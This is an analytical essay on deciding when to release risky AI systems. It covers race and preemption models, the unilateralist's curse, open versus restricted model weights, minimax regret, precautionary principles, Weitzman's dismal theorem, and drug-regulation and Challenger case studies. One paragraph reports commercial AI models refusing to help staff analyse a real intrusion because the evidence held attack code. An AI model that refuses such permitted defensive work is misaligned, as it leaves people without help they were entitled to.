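Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on a race to deploy, because a side that waits while the other deploys suffers the same catastrophe. Suppose deployment costs 10 and has an 80% chance of going well, the winner takes the whole prize, and a catastrophe costs each side 1,000. Deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 262.5, but each side will deploy to stop the other from winning once the prize is worth more than 12.5. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the first threshold would rise to 2,512.5 and the second would stay at 12.5.

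The size of the catastrophe cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys at the same risk, which amounts to setting *q* at 100%. The size matters as soon as there is some chance that holding will prevent the catastrophe. For the company, a loss of 2,000 units instead of 200 would make holding the better choice at any *q* below 94%. The paper's revised version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes a condition that turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game in which mutual restraint is stable.

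Tan also considers a side that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The worse a catastrophe would be, the more reason that side has to go faster, because releasing first keeps out the system it considers more dangerous. Both rivals can believe their own system is safer, but at least one of them must be wrong.

Liability can discourage a rushed release because only the side that deploys has to pay it, so it doesn't cancel out. Agreeing to split the prize equally also removes each side's reason to hurry. But if the winner takes everything, under the model's equations the liability would have to be as large as the catastrophe, which no company could pay. (Tan's printed formula gives a liability of zero in this case, which contradicts the rest of the model.) Verification can slow a race while both sides are far from deployment, but near the end it may speed it up if a side learns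 it is about to lose and deploys an unsafe system in desperation.

### One mistaken optimist is enough

These models assume that the competitors want to win. Harm can also come from people who want only the common good but disagree about what would serve it. Suppose five companies could each release the same unsafe system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

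1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably paid too much. Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the other bidders' estimates suggest the winner overpaid. A group can act too often even if no member is biased, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Five companies that each test a system once are in much the same position as one company that tests it five times and keeps the best result.

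For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia by the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits became one of the country's worst pests.

The curse can also set off a race. If the company had six rivals whose systems had the same flaw, and each rival was 10% likely to release its system by mistake, *q* would be 47%. By the earlier calculation, the company should then release at once, even though none of its rivals was trying to beat it.

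The simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is for the companies to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. If they can't, or if they still disagree afterward, each can ask what the system is probably worth if all the others have judged it too dangerous. The larger the group, the higher a company's own estimate of the benefit must be to justify release. In the paper's numerical example, where 1 is the typical size of an error in these estimates, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. With two actors the estimate should be above 0.54, and with four it should be above 1.

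To keep the chance that at least one of five companies releases an unsafe system at 10%, each company's own chance must be only 2.1%. With the bell-curve test used earlier, each company would then flag nearly half of all safe systems. Only about 2% of safe systems would fail all five tests, so users would still nearly always get a safe system from at least one company. This calculation assumes that the companies' errors are independent. Companies that use the same tests will make many of the same mistakes, which weakens both the curse and this remedy.

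Another remedy is to let the group decide. If the five companies took a majority vote, an unsafe system would get the three mistaken votes needed for release less than 1% of the time. Letting any one company decide for all five would still reduce the risk from 41% to 10%. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to this until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines the following year. A vote does little good if one member intends to go ahead whatever the result, and Bostrom and colleagues discuss whether such a member should have a vote.

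### The same curse for those who can block

A group in which any member can veto a release has the opposite problem. If five regulators each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system unsafe, and any one of them can stop it, they will block 41% of safe systems. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse "with merely the sign reversed", and give the UN Security Council veto as an example.

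A mistaken veto does more harm the longer it lasts. In the example, where 95% of systems are safe, five companies that can each release a system alone lose 4.1 units on average through mistaken releases. Five regulators that can each impose a six-month hold lose 2.3 units through mistaken holds. If their vetoes are permanent, the regulators lose 46.7 units. So it may be reasonable to let any one of several bodies delay a release, but permanently blocking one should require wider agreement.

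Some critics think people invoke the curse too freely, and the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* complains that they do so when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that we may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. They also suggest that the vote might include people affected by the decision, who could have supported Ellsberg.

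Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects to the claim that the curse afflicts all agents, even rational ones. The objection is fair and consistent with the second remedy, since an actor that knows it may be the most optimistic can allow for that. But the actor has to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and a company with secretive rivals may not know this.

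### Whom a hold delays

Even if no rival company releases a similar system, the people a hold is meant to stop may steal the model, train another on its answers or use a foreign one. Commey compares four policies for an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and calculates which is best for society under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of cases in which it is best |
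|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through the developer | Severe misuse by casual attackers, and skilled attackers who are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then public weights | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from wide defensive use | 31.3% |
| Public weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse | 43.6% |
| Public weights with few restrictions | Very little misuse | 6.8% |

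These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

Commey's central result is that restricting a model delays defenders more than skilled attackers if the attackers find substitutes faster. In the baseline, defenders take about 1.4 years on average to find one, a few months longer than attackers. After one year of restriction, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute but only 50% of the defenders, so releasing the model would add more to the defenders' capability than to the attackers'.

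This doesn't show that the developer should release the model. Casual attackers, who have few ways to find a substitute, gain almost the full capability from a release. The model may also be much more useful for attack than for defence, and defenders may be too few or too slow to use it. Publishing the weights is also irreversible. In some fields defenders may find substitutes faster than attackers, which reverses the result. Commey's rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

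Safeguards can also reverse the ranking. They may discourage casual attackers even when skilled ones can remove them, but they also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines.

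### A head start for defenders

Giving defenders the model early helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's baseline rates for defenders (μ = 2.5) and attackers (λ = 0.95), a one-year window succeeds 70% of the time. A two-month window, about as long as the restricted stage of Claude Mythos Preview, succeeds 32% of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless one would do no better. Commey therefore recommends ending the window when defenders have tested and installed their repairs, rather than on a fixed date.

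Landolt and colleagues are more optimistic about early access. In their model, defenders benefit from having better AI than attackers, and how good either side's AI is overall matters little. Early access gives defenders that advantage, whereas publishing the new AI gives it to both sides and withholding it leaves both with the old one. But the attackers in this model stay a generation behind until the public release, while Commey's attackers may find a substitute at any time. Landolt and colleagues also took their estimates of what each side could do from a panel of language models, which is weak evidence for the length of a real early-access window.

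In their model, publishing a repair also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the repair yet. Finding flaws faster therefore helps defenders less if users still take months to update.

### Rushing to be first, and mandatory waits

Qi models two firms deciding when to release systems that become better and safer the longer the firms work on them. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market, so each is willing to release earlier than the other, up to the point where releasing first with a worse system is worth no more than releasing second with a better one.

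In Qi's main example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. A firm with no competitors would release at time 2.40, when its system had reached 91% of its potential quality. The best time for society is slightly later, at 2.64. Competition between two firms brings the release forward to 0.38, when quality is only 32%. With a third firm, the release would come at about 0.17 if the first to release still took 70%. A tax equal to the harm would delay the release only to 0.78, because the firms would still be racing.

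Qi argues that a mandatory wait between announcing a finished system and releasing it makes matters worse. Qi assumes that development stops at the announcement, as it might if a regulator had to examine a fixed version. Firms would then announce earlier by the length of the wait and release at the same time as before, but with a less developed system. In the example, a wait of 0.19 lowers social welfare from −0.59 to −1.14.

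The model's own equations don't support this claim. Let *a* be the time of the announcement, Δ the length of the wait, *r* the discount rate and *v(a)* the value of a system finished at time *a*. A firm's payoff is

e^(−r(a + Δ)) × v(a) × market share = e^(−rΔ) × [e^(−ra) × v(a) × market share].

The part in square brackets is the payoff without a wait. The wait multiplies the payoffs from going first and second by the same factor, so it doesn't affect when a firm prefers one to the other. In the proof, Qi divides out this factor and recovers the original condition, but moves the announcement forward anyway. The firms should announce at 0.38, as before, and release systems of the same quality 0.19 later. Welfare would rise very slightly, to about −0.58, because a release that does more harm than good would happen later.

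Firms would announce earlier in a different case, where they can keep improving their systems during the wait. They would still release the same system on the same day, so a short wait would have no effect. But a wait longer than the whole race would force them to release better systems.

A mandatory wait can still make a release less safe if the company has a fixed release date. Suppose a company has promised to release a system in six months. The system's risk is now 5%, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% each month. Without a wait, the risk at release would be 2.7%. If a new rule froze the system for those six months, the risk would still be 5%. A regulator could avoid this by allowing safety repairs during the wait and then rechecking the system.

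Qi lists three conditions for a wait to backfire: development stops, competition is intense, and the benefits of being first come with the announcement. The last condition does not make the result hold, because if profits began at the announcement, the extra factor would disappear and the firms would again announce at 0.38.

Companies also learn nothing during Qi's wait, and in the running example such a hold is worse than releasing at once. If a mandatory six-month wait ended with a reliable answer, every company would get the 108.3 units of a joint hold, and none would have to fear being overtaken. The regulator should therefore require a review or, as Qi prefers, a minimum quality standard. In Qi's model the right standard gives the best possible result, but this assumes the regulator can measure how safe a system is.

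A national rule also restrains only the rivals it covers. If there is still a more than 43% chance that foreign companies would release a system with the same flaw during the six months, the rule would make domestic companies wait when releasing was the better choice.

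## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The company can only guess how likely a foreign rival is to release first, and its 5% estimate for its own system may not be much more reliable. A new kind of system has no long record like the ones insurers have of how often houses burn down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses "risk" for cases where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, "uncertainty" where they know only the outcomes, and "ignorance" where they can't list all the outcomes. Most rules for deciding without probabilities are meant for uncertainty, so they still need a complete list of possible outcomes.

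An exact probability isn't credible if it depends on an assumption that nobody can defend. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this "incredible certitude" and recommends giving a range instead. Suppose the company bases its 5% on 100 similar systems. It knows what became of 60 of them, and 3 of those proved unsafe. The 5% is right only if the other 40 were unsafe at about the same rate. Without an assumption about those 40, the company can say only that the share of unsafe systems is between 3%, if none of them was unsafe, and 43%, if all of them were.

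The range of 3% to 43% may be enough to decide. The six-month hold is better than releasing now at any probability above 2.9%, and it is better than refusing for good throughout the range. The company needs a further rule only if the best choice changes within the range. For example, if holding were not an option, releasing would be better than refusing at 3% but worse at 43%.

### Maximin and minimax regret

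Suppose the company has no idea how likely the system is to be unsafe. Under *maximin*, it chooses the option whose worst result is the least bad. An option's *regret* is how much worse its result is than that of the best option in the same state of the world. Under *minimax regret*, the company chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Choice | Result if safe | Result if unsafe | Worst result | Largest regret |
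|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 120 | −200 | −200 | 200 |
| Hold for six months, then release only if safe | 114 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Maximin rules out immediate release but ranks the hold and permanent refusal equally, since the worst outcome of each is zero. The company can break the tie in favour of the hold, which is never worse than refusing and is much better if the system is safe. But if the review lost even 0.1 units, permanent refusal would rank first under maximin, and the company would give up the chance of 114 units to save 0.1. Maximin would also rule out immediate release even if an unsafe system could lose only 1 unit.

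Minimax regret favours the hold because it counts lost benefits as well as harm. It can also disagree with maximin about what caution requires. The encyclopedia describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and a chemical might save it. The chemical would do 5 units of harm to animals that drink the water, and the death of the lake would be a loss of 12. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will recover without treatment, survive only if treated, or die either way. Treating the lake could lose 17 units and doing nothing could lose at most 12, so maximin, which Hansson considers the cautious rule, favours doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 for treatment and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours treatment.

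Minimax regret can also set the cut-off of a safety test. Manski shows that the average regret of a decision based on a test is the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it causes. For the bell-curve test used earlier, the company should choose the cut-off at which 200 times the false-pass rate equals 6 times the false-alarm rate. The test would then catch 98.5% of unsafe systems and flag 51% of safe ones, and the average loss would be 3.1 units whether the system was safe or not. If the 5% estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe were right, the best cut-off would lose 2.1 units on average, so not relying on that estimate would add about 1 unit to the average loss.

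The main fault of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice, so anyone who controls the list of options can influence the decision. Suppose the company can also run the two-month pilot with 5% of users, which yields 118.1 units if the system is safe and loses 10 if it isn't. The pilot's largest regret is 10 and the hold's is 6, so the company still chooses the hold. Then someone proposes a rushed worldwide launch that would yield 130 units if the system is safe and lose 400 if it isn't. The company rejects the launch, but 130 is now the best possible result for a safe system. The hold's largest regret rises to 16 and the pilot's only to 11.9, so by this rule the company should switch to the pilot.

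### Releasing to a fraction of users

If the company can release the system to some users now and make the rest wait for the review, it can reduce its largest regret a little further. Suppose it releases to a fraction *z* of users and the harm is proportional to their number. It loses 6 × (1 − z) units if the system is safe and 200 × z if it is unsafe. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

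z = 6 / 206 = 2.9%.

This number equals the release threshold because both depend only on how the delay cost compares with the loss. *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture* (Manski, 2009) developed this argument for *diversification*, in which a planner gives different treatments to people who look identical. Some people then certainly get the worse treatment, but the planner avoids the risk of giving it to everyone.

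Diversification reduces the company's largest regret only slightly, from 6 units to 5.8 (200 × 6 / 206), by the general formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). It helps more when the two possible losses are closer in size. For example, if the company could only release or refuse for good, releasing to 37.5% of users would cut the largest regret from 120 units to 75.

Unlike a pilot, this partial release would reduce the largest regret even if the company learned nothing from it. Manski also recommends adjusting the fraction as evidence comes in, which would make it more like a staged release. If a single copy can cause the whole loss, neither a partial release nor a pilot gives any protection. Laws or social norms may also require equal treatment, as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out. It is also hard to tell a patient that they must wait because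 of a lottery.

### Using a range of probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret, as used so far, leave out whatever the company knows about the probability. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility*, in which the decision-maker works out each option's expected value at every probability in a set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

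Suppose the company is confident only that the chance of the system being unsafe is between 1% and 4%. Releasing and holding both have their lowest value at 4%, where releasing is worth 107.2 units and holding 109.4, so the company should hold. In this example, the rule amounts to comparing the top of the range with the 2.9% threshold. If the range ran from 0 to 100%, the rule would be the same as maximin.

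Minimax regret gives a different answer for the same range. Suppose the company measures regret against the choice it would make if it knew the true probability. Releasing is at most 2.2 units worse than holding, when the probability is 4%. Holding is at most 3.9 units worse than releasing, when the probability is 1%. Releasing has the smaller maximum regret, so under this rule the company should release. Here the rule is equivalent to comparing the middle of the range, 2.5%, with the threshold.

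Under either rule, people will disagree about the ends of the range instead of a single probability. One pessimistic expert who says 10% can change the decision from release to hold, so the company needs a reason for including or excluding that expert's estimate. Without one, the range is no easier to defend than a single probability.

Distrusting a probability is also different from fearing the outcome. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates the two and argues that precaution is better justified by giving worse outcomes more attention, which people can do even when they know the probabilities. A company that especially fears the 200-unit loss should openly give that loss more weight instead of widening its probability range.

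### The precautionary principle

Many treaties and laws deal with poorly understood dangers through the *precautionary principle*, which has more than 20 definitions. The best-known weak form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Under this form, the company couldn't dismiss a hold merely because nobody had proved the system dangerous, but it would still have to work out whether the hold was worth the delay.

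A group of scientists, lawyers and activists agreed on the strong form of the precautionary principle in the 1998 Wingspread Statement. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, doesn't mention cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) quotes an even stricter version, which would ban an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. The company's imaginary review could meet that standard, but real tests almost never could, because a system with a small failure rate can still pass every trial in a long run.

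Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak form but argues that the strong one forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. One of his examples is a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water. Keeping the old limit might have led to over 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But spending on regulation makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. By the lowest estimate Sunstein cites, society loses one life for every $7 million spent, so the new limit might cause almost 30 deaths a year. He stresses that these estimates are disputed, but the strong form doesn't require proof, so it would forbid both limits.

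The principle would forbid all the company's options too. If the units are lives, an immediate release could lose 200, a permanent refusal 120 and a six-month hold 6. Sunstein suspects that it seems to give guidance only because people have one danger in mind and overlook the others.

Defenders reply that he is attacking a version few people hold. According to the encyclopedia, most formulations cover only severe dangers, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. These points weaken the charge of paralysis, but they also mean someone has to compare the risks on both sides.

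The philosopher Stephen Gardiner makes the principle more precise by restricting maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence;
- the decider cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees;
- the rejected options could have unacceptable results;
- the threats are realistic.

If a company distrusted its 5% estimate and a 200-unit loss would ruin it, it could use these conditions to justify a hold, which gives up only 6 units compared with releasing. The conditions could hardly justify never releasing the system, unless the company cared little about 120 units.

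In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel objects that Gardiner has chosen the easy cases, in which rules that usually conflict recommend the same action. The example supports Steel's objection, because expected value at 5%, minimax regret and maximin with its tie broken all favour the hold. Gardiner hoped to work outwards from this core to harder cases, but the core doesn't show which rule to follow in those cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that precautionary practices can be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong.

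Steel's own answer to Sunstein is *proportionality*, which has two parts. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid that precaution. Efficiency means choosing, from the precautions that pass this test, the one that loses the least. Suppose the company's version forbids any step that could plausibly lose 100 units or more. This excludes immediate release and permanent refusal but allows the six-month hold. If a two-month review would produce the same result, efficiency favours it over the six-month hold.

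This version avoids paralysis only because the limit is 100 units. With a limit of 5, it would also forbid the hold. Setting the limit takes much the same judgement as estimating the delay cost and the loss, though it doesn't require an exact probability.

Quiggin (2004), in *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, defends precaution as a correction for a common bias. Every model leaves something out, and Quiggin argues that the omissions usually make an option look better than it is, especially when people understand it poorly. Suppose the company's analysts calculate a 1% chance that the system is unsafe, which is low enough for release. If there is a 10% chance that they have missed something important, and the system would then be 25% likely to be unsafe, the overall probability is

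0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 25% = 3.4%,

which is above the threshold. The correction supports holding because the company understands a hold better than a release. It gives less guidance when both options are poorly understood, as when a country that gives up nuclear power burns more coal instead.

### Precaution as one end of a scale

Kaivanto argues that the weak precautionary principle is compatible with its supposed opposite, the *innovation principle*. Industry groups in the European Union have promoted the innovation principle since 2013 to make regulators consider how their rules affect innovation. In Kaivanto's account, both principles come from signal detection theory, which sets a test's cut-off according to how bad each kind of error would be. The company set the cut-off for its safety test in the same way.

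As the loss *L* grows relative to the delay cost *D*, the cut-off becomes stricter, until the company should hold back practically every system without waiting for better evidence. This is the weak precautionary principle, which Kaivanto compares to a red light. When *D* is far larger than *L*, the company should release practically every system, which is the weak innovation principle, or green light. The amber light covers the cases in between, where the company should wait and monitor.

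The better the test, the more unequal the costs must be before the company should hold almost regardless of the result. Kaivanto measures a test's quality by the distance between the two bell curves, in standard deviations. The distance is 2.1 for the company's test, and the best cut-off flags about 20% of safe systems. In one of Kaivanto's illustrations, the distance is only 0.2. With a test that weak, the company's best cut-off would flag 99.7% of safe systems and 99.8% of unsafe ones, so the company should hold almost regardless of the result. The loss would have to be about 340,000 units, instead of 200, to justify flagging as many safe systems with the better test.

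This may help explain why debates about new technology become polarised. For someone who doesn't trust the scientists, the distance is zero and no test result matters, so even a slight difference in how people judge the costs puts one person at the red light and another at the green.

The account helps explain when precaution is justified, but it still needs a value for *p*, so it doesn't help when nobody trusts the estimate of *p*. It also needs a measure of how bad each error would be. Kaivanto concludes that the account doesn't suit general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all the ways people will use them.

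### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The analysis so far has assumed that the worst possible loss is a fixed number. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman showed that uncertainty about probabilities can make the expected value of preventing a catastrophe unlimited. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Suppose future changes in people's consumption follow a bell curve whose width they must estimate from a limited number of observations. They have to allow for the curve being wider than it looks. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with *fat tails*, in which probability falls much more slowly toward the extremes than it does under a bell curve. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people when they are poorer. In Weitzman's model, this worth grows exponentially with the size of a disaster, while the disaster's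 probability shrinks only as a power of its size. Because the worth eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, the model implies that society should be willing to give up any amount today for one more guaranteed unit in the future.

People can learn about ordinary results by collecting more data, but extreme results are too rare to learn about this way. In his climate example, Weitzman used a 5% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1% chance that it would warm by more than 20°C, and he called these figures extremely crude.

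An economist can remove the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum. Weitzman based this minimum on how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. If a life is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level. If it is worth 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%. But then the value of preventing a catastrophe depends heavily on this minimum, which nobody knows for civilisation as a whole.

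Suppose the company would lose at least 200 units from an unsafe release, and the chance of losing more than a given amount halves each time that amount quadruples. If the company assumes that the loss can't exceed 20,000 units, the average loss from an unsafe release is 3,800, and the threshold for a six-month hold is 0.16%. Raising the assumed limit to 2 million raises the average to 39,800 and lowers the threshold to 0.015%. To learn which limit was right, the company would have to see what happened in the worst tenth of unsafe releases.

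Weitzman accepts one exception, when we know in advance that the total damage is limited. A trial of a non-infectious drug on 1,000 patients can't kill more than 1,000 people. Damage is similarly limited if a developer truly confines a system to a small group, but not if it publishes an AI model's weights.

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem's unlimited loss arises only under restricted conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports another of his objections, that the theorem implies the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. That values the loss at 10²⁴ dollars, or roughly ten billion years of the world's present output. The world was spending perhaps $4 million a year on tracking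 dangerous asteroids. People may spend too little on such dangers, but correct mathematics is not enough to justify a theory that recommends paying $10 trillion.

Nordhaus's objection is a strong argument against using the theorem to set a budget, but it doesn't answer Weitzman's narrower point that the result of an analysis can depend on an arbitrary limit. A company whose decision changes with the limit should say so and look for ways to reduce the possible damage.

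### When a loss counts as infinite

Some people refuse to trade certain values, such as the survival of a species, for any benefit. Representing such a value in the release formula makes *L* infinite. The threshold D / (D + L) is then zero, so release is ruled out if there is any chance of the loss. A safety test that lowered the chance from 5% to one in a trillion would not change the decision.

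Expected value also can't rank two options that both carry some chance of an infinite loss. Suppose releasing now carries a 5% chance of the catastrophe, and there is a 10% chance that a rival will release a system with the same flaw during the company's hold. The hold then carries a 0.5% chance of the catastrophe. It is ten times safer, but both options have an infinite expected loss. Kaivanto traces the problem to the *continuity axiom* of decision theory, which says that for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. No such gamble exists when the worst outcome is an infinite loss.

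The philosopher Martin Peterson used a related condition in 2006 to argue that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule. Under this condition, a lower chance of a fatal outcome can make up for worse chances among the other outcomes. Boyer-Kassem (2017) replies in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* that catastrophes and ordinary benefits may not be comparable in this way, and that Peterson's proof assumes people can list every possible outcome. These objections weaken the proof, but a company that accepts them still needs a way to choose when every option carries a risk of catastrophe.

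It could choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and consider other costs only to break ties. That would favour the hold here, but it would also justify giving up all 120 units to reduce the chance by one in a trillion. A large but finite loss works better. With the rival in the picture, holding is better than releasing if

0.045 × L > 5.7,

which is true for any loss above about 127 units. The company can therefore choose the hold without deciding whether the catastrophe would cost a thousand units or a trillion.

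## Who decides, and how the rule is written and kept

The thresholds so far include every gain and loss in full, whoever it affects. But regulators mostly fear being blamed for visible harm, while developers collect the revenue from a release and bear only part of the harm it causes.

Suppose a regulator feels the whole loss from an unsafe release but only a tenth of the delay cost, while a developer feels the whole delay cost but only a tenth of the loss. The last column gives the longest wait each should accept for a clear answer about the company's system.

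| Decider | Delay cost of a six-month hold | Loss if unsafe | Release if p is below | Longest wait at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everything | 6 | 200 | 2.9% | 10.5 months |
| Regulator | 0.6 | 200 | 0.3% | 105 months |
| Developer | 6 | 20 | 23% | 1 month |

The regulator and the developer would disagree about every system with a risk between 0.3% and 23%, even if both were honest and agreed about the evidence.

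### Why regulators fear one error more

Thalidomide was a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. In 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. She was worried about nerve damage, and nobody knew yet that the drug harmed unborn children. By the time the German company withdrew it in November 1961, the drug had injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Richardson-Merrell had given samples to doctors.

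President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and in October 1962 Congress amended the drug law. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer start selling one just because the FDA had let the deadline pass. Officials faced much less scrutiny for delaying a good drug than for approving a bad one. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, complained in 1974 that Congress had held countless hearings on the agency's approvals, but he couldn't find a single one on its failure to approve a drug.

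The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm from the 1962 amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the size of the drug market to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law. The prediction was close to the earlier average of just over 40 a year, but companies introduced about 16 a year after 1962. He also looked for a benefit. If companies had been selling many useless drugs before 1962, doctors should have gradually stopped prescribing them, but he found little sign of that. He concluded that the amendments hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

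Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much. In 1978 the economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had no such law. That leaves roughly a factor of two to attribute to American regulation. Prescriptions were also a poor test of whether drugs worked. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products from before 1962, it found that nearly a third of them, which doctors had been prescribing for years, were ineffective.

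The economist Alex Tabarrok calls the people who die waiting for a drug an "invisible graveyard". For example, the FDA approved the beta-blocker timolol for heart attack survivors in November 1981. The trial that showed it saved lives had been published only that April. Estimates at the time were that timolol would save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year, and critics concluded that every year of delay had killed that many people. The harm from delay starts on the day patients could have had the drug, but the FDA can't be blamed for the period before the evidence existed. In the 1970s, the beta-blocker its critics had most wanted was an earlier one, practolol, which its maker withdrew from general use in Britain after it damaged patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen.

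Approving a drug too easily can kill as many people as delaying one, and the deaths can be just as hard to see. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after a six-month priority review. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, when a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA safety official, told the Senate that it had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and strokes in the United States, and that 30% to 40% of those people had probably died. That would be 5,000 to 11,000 deaths a year, about as many as critics attributed to the delay of timolol. Graham's estimate is uncertain because he projected it from trials and an insurer's records.

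Vioxx complicates the usual account of regulators' incentives. Doctors noticed thalidomide's harm because the drug caused injuries they almost never saw otherwise. Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common, so no one could tell which patients would have been well without it. A regulator that fears visible harm will therefore be too strict about drugs that cause otherwise rare injuries and too lenient about drugs that cause common ones.

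Congress has also changed the incentives since Peltzman wrote. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return aims to finish reviews by set dates. By the 2000s the FDA usually reviewed drugs faster than its European and Canadian counterparts. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed the analysis, but a deadline does give reviewers a reason to fear delay that they otherwise lack.

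### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and cold rubber seals slowly. The rings had been no colder than 53°F (12°C) on any previous flight, and the forecast was below freezing. NASA managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive because rings had been damaged on a warm day too. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

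NASA and Thiokol both had reasons to launch. NASA had promised an ambitious schedule, and Thiokol wanted to keep its largest customer. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the presidential commission on the accident that NASA had expected the engineers to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. Normally a contractor had to show that its rocket was ready to fly.

The engineers had stronger evidence than they realised. Their charts showed only the flights with damaged rings, but the commission looked at all 24. Rings had been damaged on each of the four coldest flights and on only three of the other 20. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest would be among the seven flights with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

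The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later used data from before the Challenger accident to estimate the risk of a catastrophic O-ring failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for a 60°F day. By these estimates, the launch was likely to succeed, so nobody could have proved beforehand that it would fail. But waiting would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points, which was worthwhile unless the delay would have done more than 11% as much harm as losing the crew and the shuttle.

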